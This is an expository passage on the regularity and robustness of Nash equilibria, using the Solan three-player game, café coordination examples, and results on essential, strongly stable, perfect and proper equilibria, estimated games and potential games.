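E. Solan and O. N. Solan constructed a three-player game that shows what can happen instead. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, uses it as his running example. Each player chooses $a$ or $b$, and $b$ always pays 0. The payoff from $a$ depends on the other two. If we seat the players in a circle, so that player 2 comes after player 1, player 3 after player 2, and player 1 after player 3, the rule is the same for everyone:

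| Next player | Player after that | Payoff from $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | 1 |
| $a$ | $b$ | 3 |
| $b$ | $a$ | $-5$ |
| $b$ | $b$ | 1 |

If everyone chooses $a$ with probability 1/2, the four cases are equally likely and the expected payoff of $a$ is $(1 + 3 - 5 + 1)/4 = 0$, the same as that of $b$. Every strategy is in use in this equilibrium, so it cannot have a first-order fault.

Write the probabilities of $a$ as $\tfrac12 + z$ for player 1, $\tfrac12 + x$ for player 2 and $\tfrac12 + y$ for player 3. The payoff gaps of $a$ over $b$ are then

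$$4(x - y + xy), \qquad 4(y - z + yz), \qquad 4(z - x + zx).$$

At the equilibrium, each player's gap rises at rate 4 with the next player's probability and falls at rate 4 with the remaining player's. With three players and two strategies each, the determinant is the sum of two products, one for each direction around the circle of players. Here the products are $4 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 = 64$ and $(-4)(-4)(-4) = -64$, so the determinant is zero and the equilibrium is second-order degenerate. The Jacobian maps to zero the direction in which all three players raise their probability of $a$ by the same amount.

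The equilibrium is nevertheless isolated, as we can see by eliminating variables. Setting the second gap to zero gives $y = z/(1+z)$, and setting the third to zero gives $x = z/(1-z)$. Substituting both into $x - y + xy = 0$ leaves a single equation:

$$\frac{3z^2}{1 - z^2} = 0.$$

Its only solution is $z = 0$. The terms linear in $z$ cancel, as the singular Jacobian implies, leaving the square.

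Now add a small amount $\delta$ to everything player 1 can earn from $a$. The first gap becomes $4(x - y + xy) + \delta$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{3z^2}{1 - z^2} = -\frac{\delta}{4}.$$

The left side is never negative, so if $\delta$ is positive there is no solution, and no equilibrium remains near the old one. If $\delta$ is negative there are two solutions, at $z \approx \pm\sqrt{|\delta|/12}$. For example, $\delta = -0.0012$ gives $z \approx \pm 0.01$, so all three players choose $a$ with probability about 0.51 in one new equilibrium and about 0.49 in the other. The original game has one other equilibrium, in which everyone plays $a$ for certain. It is strict and stays where it is, so the total goes from two equilibria to one if $\delta$ is positive and to three if $\delta$ is negative.

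The distance moved is striking. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1 for meeting, the mixed equilibrium has $q = 1/3$. Lowering Ann's payoff from café A by 0.0012 moves $q$ by a third of that, or 0.0004. The three-player equilibrium moves 25 times as far, and the ratio gets worse as the change gets smaller:

| Payoff change | Shift in the coordination game | Shift in the three-player game |
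|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 0.000012 | 0.000004 | 0.001 |

If the payoff change is a hundred times smaller, the regular equilibrium shifts a hundred times less, but the deficient one shifts only ten times less. The deficient equilibrium has square-root sensitivity, meaning its shift scales with the square root of the payoff change. The implicit function theorem does not apply there, because it would give a finite rate of movement and the square root has an infinite slope at zero.

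The pairs made up of a game and one of its equilibria form a surface over the space of games. Van Damme describes a result by Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), who proved that this surface is a deformed copy of the space of games, with folds but no holes, gaps or knots. The Solan game sits under a crease, where the surface is vertical. The fold has two sheets above games on one side of the crease and none above games on the other.

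An isolated equilibrium can move by about the square root of a small payoff change only in games with at least three players. With two players, the equilibrium conditions for each pair of supports are linear equations and inequalities, and changing the payoffs amounts to shifting their constants. If any equilibria remain near an isolated one, their distance from it is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the payoff change. In the café example, a mixed equilibrium splits off from the corner, and its distance from the corner is roughly proportional to the penalty.

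### Deficient equilibria that survive

Some equilibria that fail the test survive all small payoff changes. In the Solan game the reduced equation starts with a square, which touches zero without crossing it, so a small shift can remove the solution. If the equation starts with a cube, a small shift only moves the solution, as with $x^3 = u$. Pahl gives an example of this, a three-player game whose players have two, three and three strategies. The Jacobian is singular at a fully mixed equilibrium, but the reduced equation starts with a cube and the equilibrium is essential. It can still move much more than the payoffs do, by a distance of the order of the cube root of the payoff change.

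An equilibrium with an unused best reply can also survive if using the reply makes it less attractive. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies. Ann wins 1 from Ben if their coins match and loses 1 to him otherwise. A third player, Cleo, can stay out and get 0, or come in and get 1 if Ben shows heads and $-1$ if he shows tails. When she comes in, Ann gets an extra 2 for showing heads. In equilibrium, Ann and Ben each show heads half the time and Cleo stays out, although her expected payoff from coming in would also be 0.

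If coming in gets better by a small $\delta$, Cleo comes in with probability $\delta$. That makes heads more attractive to Ann, so Ben must lower his probability of heads to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ to keep her indifferent. This exactly cancels Cleo's gain. If coming in gets worse, Cleo stays out and nothing else changes. In either case there is exactly one nearby equilibrium, and it moves continuously, though with a kink at $\delta = 0$. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* contains a three-player game with two equilibria that have unused best replies. Only one of them has a unique nearby equilibrium that moves continuously when payoffs change slightly.

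If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is essential, whatever its Jacobian. Every nearby game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and as the payoffs approach the original ones, these equilibria must approach the original game's only equilibrium. However, a nearby game may have many equilibria. Viossat gives a three-player game with two strategies each whose only equilibrium is pure and leaves every player with an unused best reply. Lowering one of player 3's payoffs by $\varepsilon$ turns this equilibrium into a line of equilibria, along which player 1 plays the other strategy with any probability up to $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This cannot happen in two-player games because, as Viossat notes, Jansen proved that a unique equilibrium of such a game stays unique under small payoff changes.

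### When the payoffs are estimates

In applied work the payoff change is usually an estimation error. Researchers in empirical game-theoretic analysis run a simulator many times for each outcome, average the results and solve the estimated game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that small errors can add or remove equilibria, so an equilibrium of the true game may have no counterpart in the estimated one.

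More simulation doesn't necessarily help. Take the game in which only meeting at A pays, and suppose the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. The corner at B appears in the estimated game only if, for both friends, the estimated payoff from being alone at A falls below the one from meeting at B. The probability of this is 1/4 however many simulations we run, because extra runs shrink the errors but don't make either sign more likely. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a result that the equilibria of the estimated game coincide with the true ones in the limit of infinitely many samples. But a deficient equilibrium may be no more likely to appear in the estimated game with a large finite sample than with a small one.

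Estimated payoffs almost never reproduce an exact tie, so an estimated game almost always passes the regularity test even when the true game is not regular. For example, if the estimates put player 1's payoff from $a$ in the Solan game 0.0012 too low, the equilibrium near 0.51 passes with a determinant of about 3.84. That result is doubtful because the determinant is a small difference between two products, of about 66 and 62. There is reason to doubt that an equilibrium is regular when a payoff gap is smaller than the likely error, or when such errors could bring the determinant to zero.

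One remedy is to look for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that if every estimated payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, every equilibrium of the true game is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game. Each expected payoff is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gain from a deviation is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. Conversely, every $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game is a $4\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true one. The theorem does not require the equilibria to be regular. When a bonus of 0.0012 removes the mixed equilibrium of the Solan game, the old strategies remain an approximate equilibrium, since player 1 can gain only 0.0006 by switching to $a$.

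The bounds on $\varepsilon$ can be very cautious. In the survey's example of an auction game with 20 simulations per outcome, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ is about 5.63, but no player in the true game could gain more than 0.01 by deviating from the equilibrium of the estimated game. Randomly resampling the simulated payoffs and checking the equilibrium against each new version of the game gave a much tighter figure of 0.72 at the 95% level. Solving each resampled game afresh can also expose a fragile equilibrium, because such an equilibrium will tend to be missing from some of them.

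However, a small gain from deviating is a poor guide to where the true equilibrium is. In the Solan game, if all three players choose $a$ with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, nobody can gain more than 0.0002 by deviating. In the coordination game, if both friends raise their probability of going to A by 0.01 from 1/3, each can gain about 0.02, a hundred times as much. The approximate equilibria around a deficient equilibrium therefore spread over a much wider region than those around a regular one.

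A deficient equilibrium is hard to locate precisely when payoffs are estimated by simulation. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so locating a regular equilibrium ten times as precisely takes about 100 times as many simulations. Where a deficient equilibrium moves with the square root of the payoff error, the same gain in precision takes about 10,000 times as many, and if the error has the wrong sign, there is no nearby equilibrium.

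## Which robustness properties does regularity guarantee?

A regular equilibrium is isolated, quasi-strict, essential and strongly stable. It is also perfect and proper, which means it survives rare mistakes by the players. Van Damme proved in 1981 that regularity implies essentialness, quasi-strictness, perfection and properness. Isolation and strong stability follow from the implicit function theorem.

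### Small payoff changes

An essential equilibrium, a concept Wu and Jiang introduced in 1962, has at least one equilibrium near it in every nearby game, but it may have several, and these may appear and vanish as the payoffs vary. Strong stability, which Kojima, Okada and Shindoh defined in 1985, requires that every nearby game have exactly one equilibrium near the original and that this equilibrium move continuously with the payoffs.

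Let $\sigma^*$ be a regular equilibrium of a game $u^*$. By the implicit function theorem, the test equations have exactly one solution $\sigma(u)$ near $\sigma^*$ for every game $u$ near $u^*$, and this solution varies smoothly with $u$. Not every solution is an equilibrium, so two points still need checking.

- **There is at most one nearby equilibrium.** Close to $\sigma^*$, every reference strategy still has positive probability, so every equilibrium there solves the equations, and they have only one solution.
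- **The solution is an equilibrium.** The strategies in use at $\sigma^*$ keep positive probabilities, so the equations force their payoff gaps to be zero. An unused strategy $k$ has a strictly negative gap at $\sigma^*$, and a small enough change leaves it negative. The equation $\sigma_i(r_i)\,\sigma_i(k)\,G_i^k = 0$ can then hold only if $\sigma_i(k) = 0$, so $k$ stays unused and still pays less.

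The second point depends on quasi-strictness. In the café game where meeting at B gives payoffs $t$ and $2t$, the indifference equations still have a solution at $t = -0.01$, but its values, $p \approx -0.02$ and $q \approx -0.005$, are not probabilities.

So $\sigma^*$ is strongly stable, and therefore essential. It is also isolated, because the nearby games include $u^*$ itself, which has only one equilibrium near $\sigma^*$. Small payoff changes also leave the supports the same, so they adjust the probabilities without bringing any new strategy into play.

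The solution is differentiable as well as continuous, so we can calculate how fast an equilibrium probability changes with a payoff. Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, extend this to games that continue over time, such as competition between firms that invest, enter and leave a market. In these games the players' actions affect both current payoffs and the next state. If we hold the value of continued play fixed, the players face an ordinary game in each state, and the regularity test applies to the whole family of these games together. Although the value of continued play itself depends on the equilibrium, they show that regular equilibria are strongly stable and respond differentiably to payoffs. This matters to economists who estimate a firm's payoffs from data, always with some error, and then predict the effect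 of a small policy change.

Viossat notes that if all equilibria of a game are strongly stable, the game has finitely many equilibria and every nearby game has the same number. Each original equilibrium has exactly one equilibrium close to it in the nearby game. Small enough payoff changes create no equilibria far from the original ones, because a sequence of such equilibria in games approaching the original would have a limit point, and that point would be an additional equilibrium of the original game.

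### Small mistakes

Reinhard Selten proposed perfect equilibrium in 1975 to exclude equilibria that depend on players never making mistakes. An equilibrium is perfect if there are strategy combinations arbitrarily close to it that give every pure strategy positive probability and against which every player's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply.

In the game where Ann and Ben benefit only from meeting at café A, both going to café B is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is not perfect, because Ann strictly prefers A if there is any chance that Ben goes there by mistake.

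Perfection places no restriction on which mistakes are likely, and this can make it too easy to satisfy. Suppose we add a third café, C, which is bad for both friends. They always receive the same payoff:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B | Ben goes to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to A** | 1 | 0 | -2 |
| **Ann goes to B** | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| **Ann goes to C** | -2 | -1 | -1 |

If Ben means to go to B but strays to A with probability $q_A$ and to C with probability $q_C$, Ann's payoff from A exceeds her payoff from B by $q_A - q_C$. So if he strays to C more often than to A, B is her best reply. The same holds for Ben, so both going to B is now a perfect equilibrium. Yet straying to C lowers a friend's payoff by 1, while straying to A lowers it by almost nothing.

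Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) dealt with this by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones. For a small $\varepsilon$, consider strategy combinations in which every pure strategy has positive probability and, whenever one strategy gives a player a lower payoff than another, its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ times the other's. An equilibrium is proper if it is the limit of such combinations as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In the three-café game, $q_C$ must then be at most $\varepsilon q_A$. That makes A better than B for Ann, so both going to B is not proper. Myerson proved that every game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

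To see why a regular equilibrium passes both tests, suppose players choose each unused strategy with a small probability, by mistake, and we solve the indifference equations for the strategies in use. The indifference Jacobian is nonsingular, so the implicit function theorem applies again, with the mistake probabilities as the parameters. There is one solution near the equilibrium, and it approaches the equilibrium as the mistakes shrink. In this solution the used strategies earn equal payoffs. When the mistakes are small, the unused ones still earn strictly less, because they earned strictly less at the equilibrium. Every player's equilibrium strategy is therefore a best reply to these imperfect versions of play, so the equilibrium is perfect. The argument works for any choice of small mistakes, although the definition of perfection requires only one.

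For properness, we have to choose the probability of each mistake according to how much payoff it loses. If a player's unused strategies lose 1, 2 and 5 compared with the best reply, we can give them probabilities $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon^4$. These losses keep the same order close to the equilibrium, so this choice meets Myerson's condition once $\varepsilon$ is small. If two unused strategies lose the same amount at the equilibrium, the mistakes may determine which one is worse nearby, and that order in turn restricts the mistakes' probabilities. A fixed-point argument like the one behind Nash's theorem shows that a consistent choice exists.

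### Do any of these properties imply regularity?

With three or more players, none of the six properties alone implies regularity. Five deficient equilibria show that some of the properties can hold without others. Four of them are familiar: the corner at café B, the mixed equilibrium of the Solan game, Pahl's equilibrium whose reduced equation starts with a cubic term, and the equilibrium of the matching-pennies game with Cleo.

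The fifth comes from a game in which one player hides a penny heads up or tails up and the other either guesses the side or grabs the penny. A correct guess wins the penny, and grabbing always wins it. In every equilibrium the second player grabs, so the first player is indifferent between heads and tails. Only the equilibrium in which the first player chooses each side with equal probability is proper, because only that choice guards against the second player guessing by mistake.

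| Deficient equilibrium | Isolated | Quasi-strict | Essential | Strongly stable | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at B when only meeting at A pays | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Hidden penny, fifty-fifty | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Solan game, mixed | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pahl's game, mixed | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Matching pennies with Cleo | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

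The mixed equilibria of the Solan game and Pahl's game are proper because they give every pure strategy positive probability. An equilibrium can therefore be perfect and proper even when its indifference Jacobian is singular. Pahl's equilibrium is essential but not strongly stable, because a payoff change can add a linear term to the reduced equation as well as a constant. The resulting equation $x^3 - cx = u$ has three solutions near zero when $c$ is small and positive and $u$ is close enough to zero.

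The Cleo game's row is the most surprising, since the game's equilibrium behaves as well as a regular one under every small payoff change. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games*, by Kojima, Okada and Shindoh, gives the condition that explains this. It replaces the smooth system of equations with a piecewise smooth one, which has a separate formula for each way of resolving a tie, and states the condition in terms of the new system's Jacobian.

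To see how this works, describe Cleo by a single number $w$. If $w$ is positive, it is the probability that she comes in. If $w$ is negative, it is her payoff gap for coming in, and she stays out. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that Ann and Ben show heads. The equilibrium equations are:

| | Ann indifferent | Ben indifferent | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$w > 0$** | $4y - 2 + 2w = 0$ | $2 - 4x = 0$ | $2y - 1 = 0$ |
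| **$w < 0$** | $4y - 2 = 0$ | $2 - 4x = 0$ | $2y - 1 - w = 0$ |

The two versions meet at the equilibrium, where $w = 0$. The Jacobian with respect to $x$, $y$ and $w$ has determinant $-16$ on both sides. Because the signs agree, the two pieces fit together without a fold, and after a small payoff change there is exactly one solution, on one side or the other.

Suppose that Cleo's arrival makes heads worse for Ann by 2 instead of better. The term $2w$ becomes $-2w$, and the determinant for $w > 0$ becomes $+16$. The two pieces now have determinants of opposite sign, so they fold over each other. If Cleo's payoff from coming in rises by a small $\delta$, no equilibrium remains nearby. If it falls by $\delta$, there are two, one in which she stays out and one in which she comes in with probability $\delta$. The ordinary test gives a zero determinant in both games, because its equations reflect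 only that Cleo has an unused best reply. The three-player example of Kojima et al. has one equilibrium of each kind.

### Why two players are simpler

For isolated equilibria of two-player games, regularity, quasi-strictness, essentiality and strong stability are equivalent.

The central result is Jansen's theorem that an isolated equilibrium of a two-player game is essential if and only if it is quasi-strict. *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* calls quasi-strict equilibria "regular", which differs from Harsanyi's use of the term. For example, the paper proves that every two-player game with a convex set of equilibria has a "regular" one. This would be false in Harsanyi's sense, because the game in which all payoffs are zero has a convex set of equilibria that are at best quasi-strict and never regular in his sense. Viossat also reads Jansen's results as being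 about quasi-strict equilibria.

When the indifference equations are linear, any quasi-strict equilibrium with a singular indifference Jacobian lies on a line segment of equilibria. An isolated quasi-strict equilibrium must therefore have a nonsingular Jacobian, so it is regular and hence essential.

For the other direction, suppose that Ann plays $x$ and Ben plays $y$ in an isolated equilibrium, and Ann has an unused best reply. Add a small bonus $\delta$ to Ann's payoff from each unused best reply, whatever Ben does, and leave Ben's payoffs unchanged. Suppose the new game had an equilibrium $(x', y')$ close to $(x, y)$.

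1. Combine the new $x'$ with the old $y$. Ann uses only strategies in $x'$ that were already best replies to $y$. Ben's payoffs have not changed, and every strategy in $y$ is also in $y'$, so $y$ is a best reply to $x'$. This pair is therefore an equilibrium of the original game. The old equilibrium is isolated, so $x' = x$.
2. Combine the old $x$ with the new $y'$. Ann's strategies in $x$ are best replies to $y'$ even when the others carry a bonus, so they are best replies without it. This pair is also an equilibrium of the original game, so $y' = y$.
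3. The new equilibrium is then the old one. But the bonus makes Ann's unused best reply strictly better than $x$, which is a contradiction.

Any bonus, however small, removes the equilibrium. The proof for two-player games combines old and new strategies, which works because Ann's incentives depend only on Ben's strategy and his only on hers. In the game with Cleo, this fails at the first step. Her bonus makes her enter with probability $\delta$, and if Ben keeps his old fifty-fifty strategy, Ann strictly prefers heads instead of being indifferent.

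Linearity also explains why a two-player game with a continuum of equilibria must have at least one that is not quasi-strict. If we follow a line of equilibria far enough, either the probability of some strategy falls to zero or the payoff of an unused strategy rises to equal that of the strategies in use. At that endpoint, a player has an unused best reply.

Viossat shows that a similar result holds for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends a strategy to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. These conditions are again linear, here in the probabilities of the outcomes, for any number of players. If a game has exactly one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium, and every nearby game also has a unique correlated equilibrium, with the same support. A unique Nash equilibrium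 has no such guarantee with three players. In Viossat's example, an arbitrarily small change to the game can produce a continuum of Nash equilibria.

Some three-player games have no quasi-strict equilibrium, and therefore no regular one, since every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict. Van Damme gives an example in his book. He also reports that Henk Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has at least one quasi-strict equilibrium.

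### What regularity does not protect against

Swenson and colleagues quote van Damme's view that regular equilibria have "all the robustness properties that one can reasonably expect equilibria to possess". That seems right for small changes in payoffs and for rare, independent mistakes, but it may be reasonable to expect more robustness than this.

Regularity guarantees that an equilibrium survives in some neighbourhood of the game, but that neighbourhood may be tiny. If every unilateral deviation from a strict equilibrium lowers the deviator's payoff by at least $m$, the equilibrium survives any change that moves each payoff by less than $m/2$, because the equilibrium payoff stays above the deviation payoff. In the café game where the payoffs from meeting at B are 0.01 and 0.02, all three equilibria are regular. But if Ann's payoff from being alone at A rises by 0.006 and her payoff from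 meeting at B falls by 0.006, she always prefers A, and two of the three equilibria disappear. For practical purposes, this game is hardly more robust than the deficient one at $t = 0$. Regularity is a yes-or-no property, so the sizes of the payoff gaps and the determinant are often more informative than whether an equilibrium is regular.

Regularity also takes the list of strategies as given, so it doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium survives when a strategy is added. A new strategy that pays more against one equilibrium destroys it, but can leave another intact. In the earlier coordination game, both friends get 2 for meeting at A and 1 for meeting at B. Now Ben can also go to B after betting with a stranger that Ann will be at A, winning 3 if she is and losing 1 if she isn't. This pays him 3 if Ann goes to A and 0 if she goes to B. Ben will never go to A, since the bet pays more if there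 is any chance that Ann is there, and going to B without the bet pays more if there is none. Ann therefore goes to B, and Ben joins her without betting. Both going to B is the only equilibrium left, although both going to A was strict and had the larger margin.

The bet is an inferior reply at the equilibrium it preserves, because it gives Ben 0 when meeting Ann at B gives him 1. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) proves that an isolated equilibrium can be made unique by adding finitely many strategies that are inferior replies at that equilibrium if and only if its index is $+1$. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game have index $+1$, so each can be made unique this way. The mixed equilibrium is also regular, but it cannot be made unique this way because its index is $-1$.

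Regularity also doesn't rule out profitable joint deviations. The equilibrium where both friends go to B is strict, and therefore regular, perfect and proper, but both would gain by moving to A together. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. In this game, only meeting at A is strong, since the mixed equilibrium gives each friend 2/3, less than they would get by meeting at either place.

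## How rare are deficient equilibria, and which kinds of game are full of them?

A game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a deficient equilibrium with probability zero. But many of the games that people study have repeated payoffs, for example because the players share a common payoff or because several combinations of strategies lead to the same result. In some of these families, deficient equilibria are the normal case. The proof that almost all games are regular helps show why, because it relies on being free to adjust certain payoffs one at a time.

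### Why almost all games are regular

Harsanyi deals with one combination of supports at a time. If player $i$ uses $\gamma_i$ pure strategies, then $m = \sum_i (\gamma_i - 1)$ probabilities describe the equilibrium, and they have to satisfy $m$ indifference equations. He takes these probabilities and most of the payoffs as given and solves for the remaining $m$ payoffs, whereas we would normally take all the payoffs as given and solve for the probabilities.

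In the original café game, write $a_{AB}$ for Ann's payoff when she goes to A and Ben goes to B, and so on. Ann is indifferent when

$$q\,a_{AA} + (1-q)\,a_{AB} = q\,a_{BA} + (1-q)\,a_{BB},$$

and we can solve this for one of her payoffs:

$$a_{AB} = a_{BB} + \frac{q}{1-q}\,(a_{BA} - a_{AA}).$$

With $q = 1/3$ and the payoffs in the table, the right side is $1 + \tfrac12(0-2) = 0$, which matches the left side. Similarly, Ben's equation gives his payoff from going to A while Ann goes to B. So given two probabilities and six of the eight payoffs, we can compute the other two payoffs of a game in which those probabilities make both friends indifferent.

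This works in every finite game. Player $i$'s equation for strategy $k$ contains the payoff that $i$ gets from $k$ when all the others play their reference strategies. Its coefficient is the product of the others' reference probabilities, which is positive, and no other indifference equation contains it. We can therefore solve each equation for its own payoff, which gives a map $\varphi$ from $m$ probabilities and $NK - m$ payoffs to a complete game with $NK$ payoffs. Both sides have dimension $NK$, and Sard's theorem requires the dimensions to be equal.

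Let $\pi$ be the probabilities, $v$ the payoffs taken as given and $\rho(\pi,v)$ the payoffs computed from them. By construction, the payoff gaps are zero for every choice of $\pi$ and $v$, so their total derivative with respect to $\pi$ is zero as well:

$$J + E\,D_\pi\rho = 0.$$

Here $J$ is the indifference Jacobian and $E$ is a diagonal matrix of the positive coefficients. So $J$ is singular exactly when $D_\pi\rho$ is, and exactly when the Jacobian of $\varphi$ is, since $\varphi$ leaves $v$ unchanged. In the café game, the derivative of $a_{AB}$ with respect to $q$ is $(a_{BA}-a_{AA})/(1-q)^2 = -4.5$. Multiplying this by minus the coefficient $1-q = 2/3$ gives $-\tfrac23 \cdot (-4.5) = 3$, the entry we found in $J$ earlier.

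A game with a singular indifference Jacobian at such an equilibrium is therefore a critical value of $\varphi$, and the critical values have measure zero by Sard's theorem. With two friends and two cafés, we can find these games directly, because $J$ is singular only if $a_{BA} = a_{AA}$ or the matching equation holds for Ben. If Ann's equation holds, the formula gives $a_{AB} = a_{BB}$ too, so she is indifferent between the cafés whatever Ben does. These two equations in the eight payoffs define a six-dimensional set.

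An unused best reply adds an equation, because its gap is zero, but it adds no probability. We can solve this equation for a payoff that the other equations don't determine, so only $NK - m - 1$ payoffs remain free. Together with the $m$ probabilities, that makes $NK - 1$ numbers, and a smooth map from $NK - 1$ dimensions cannot fill any volume in $NK$ dimensions.

A game has finitely many support combinations, such as 9 in the café game and 49 when two players have three strategies each. Each combination contributes a set of irregular games with measure zero, so all the irregular games together have measure zero.

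We still need to show that the irregular games form a closed set. Take a sequence of irregular games whose payoffs converge to those of a limiting game, and pick an irregular equilibrium of each. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges. Its limit is an equilibrium of the limiting game, because weak inequalities between continuous functions still hold in the limit. The determinant in the regularity test is also continuous and is zero along the subsequence, so it is zero at the limit, and the limiting game is irregular.

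We have to choose the reference strategies from the support of the limit, because the test is meaningless with an unused reference strategy. A strategy that players use all along the sequence may have probability zero at the limit. Strategies in the limit's support also have positive probability in every equilibrium far enough along the sequence, so switching to them does not change the test's result there.

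Since every regular game has finitely many equilibria, almost all games do.

### Walls between regular games

Deficient games have zero volume in the space of games, but they can be hard to avoid. For example, the seven-dimensional sheet of games in which Ann is indifferent between the cafés when Ben goes to B divides the eight-dimensional space in two. In the café game where meeting at B pays $t$ and $2t$, lowering $t$ through zero crosses this sheet. Any other path from a game with positive $t$ to one with negative $t$ also meets a deficient game, because the first has three equilibria and the second has one, and the number of equilibria cannot change along a path that stays among regular games. Anyone who varies a payoff should therefore expect to meet deficient games at isolated values.

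With three players, second-order faults can also form walls. In *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria*, Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025) study the equations that make every player indifferent among all their strategies. They call the set of games where solutions of these equations coincide or form a continuum the Nash discriminant. They prove that this set has one dimension less than the space of games when the numbers of strategies have what they call a balanced format, as with three players who have two strategies each. The solutions include complex numbers and values outside the range from 0 to 1, so only part of the discriminant concerns actual equilibria. The Solan game lies on this wall, between games with no fully mixed equilibrium and games with two.

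Random payoffs can also come close to a tie that allows a deficient equilibrium. If Ann's two payoffs when Ben goes to B are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they are equal with probability zero but differ by less than 0.01 with probability about 2%.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, ties are common, and only 32 of the 256 possible two-by-two games are regular. In 16 of these, neither player is ever indifferent between their two pure strategies when the other plays a pure strategy. The other 16 have exactly one such tie, which is harmless because it occurs against a strategy that the other player never wants to use.

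### Potential games

Most kinds of potential game have measure zero in the space of all games, so Harsanyi's theorem does not cover them. The number of payoffs that we can choose freely is:

| Size of game | All games | Weighted potential | Exact potential | Identical payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, two strategies each | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Two players, three strategies each | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
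| Three players, two strategies each | 24 | 21 | 19 | 8 |

In an exact potential game, all the weights are 1, so each player's gain equals the change in the potential. Two-by-two weighted potential games are an exception because they make up half of all two-by-two games.

Swenson and colleagues proved that almost all games in each of the three classes of potential games are regular. This matters in engineering, where designers often give a group of machines a common objective. Their proof starts with games in which all players have identical payoffs, where the method for general games fails.

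The reason is that the players' equations now share payoffs. Let $u_{AB}$ be the common payoff when Ann goes to A and Ben goes to B. In the general proof we would solve Ann's equation for $u_{AB}$ and Ben's for $u_{BA}$, but now both payoffs appear in both equations. The determinant of their coefficients is

$$(1-q)(1-p) - pq = 1 - p - q,$$

which is zero whenever $p + q = 1$. If both friends toss fair coins, for example, the equations have no solution unless $u_{AA} = u_{BB}$, and then they have infinitely many. In this small game we could solve for $u_{AA}$ and $u_{AB}$ instead, because their determinant is $-p$, which is never zero when Ann mixes. In general, according to Swenson and colleagues, it is not possible to construct a single map that covers all the degenerate games.

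They therefore use many maps. The indifference equations are linear in the payoffs, so we can write them as $A(x)u = 0$, where $x$ stands for the probabilities and $u$ for the list of common payoffs. In the café game, with the outcomes in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, the matrix is

$$A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} q & 1-q & -q & -(1-q) \\ p & -p & 1-p & -(1-p) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key step is to prove that the rows of $A(x)$ are always linearly independent, which follows from the signs of the entries alone. In any linear combination of the two rows whose coefficients are not both zero, some column has two terms that do not have opposite signs and are not both zero, so the combination cannot be zero. This column is AA if both coefficients are positive, and AB if Ann's is positive and Ben's is negative. Swenson and colleagues use a criterion for sign patterns to prove the same for games of any size.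 They note that this criterion did not exist when Harsanyi wrote.

Since the rows are independent, we can solve for some set of $m$ payoffs at every $x$, though the set may depend on $x$. Swenson and colleagues cover the strategy combinations with countably many small balls, choose one set of payoffs for each ball, and apply Sard's theorem on each. The critical values still have measure zero, since a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero.

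The argument for unused best replies is a dimension count. Suppose the strategies in use and the unused best replies together give $m$ independent equations on the payoffs. At least one of these strategies has probability zero, so at most $m - 1$ probabilities are free. For each choice of probabilities, the payoffs that satisfy the equations form a space of dimension $K - m$. The games with such an equilibrium therefore form a set of dimension at most $(m - 1) + (K - m) = K - 1$, which has zero volume in the $K$-dimensional space of identical-payoff games.

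Whether an exact or weighted potential game is regular depends only on its potential, not on other coordinates such as the weights. The games that are not regular therefore still have measure zero within each family.

A pattern in the potential itself can still produce deficient equilibria. For example, if Ann and Ben each get 1 for meeting at A and 0 otherwise, the game has identical payoffs, and the equilibrium where both choose B is deficient.

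### Which repeated entries do harm?

In a network game, a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their neighbours' strategies, so the payoff table repeats an entry whenever somebody outside the neighbourhood changes strategy. These repetitions do no harm to regularity. The general proof needs each of player $i$'s equations to contain a payoff that appears in no other equation, and the payoff from strategy $k$ against the neighbours' reference strategies still meets this condition. In *Algebraic Degree of Network Games*, Hu, Wang and Wang (2026) prove the closely related fact that suitable local payoffs can give the indifference equations any coefficients the network permits.

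Hu and colleagues use this to count the isolated solutions of the equations in which every strategy is in use. If we include complex solutions, this number depends, for typical payoffs, only on the network and on how many strategies each player has. When three players have two strategies each, the number is 2 if they all affect one another, and 1 if each affects only the next one in a circle. In the Solan game the two solutions coincide at the deficient equilibrium, and the small bonus that removes this equilibrium makes both solutions non-real.

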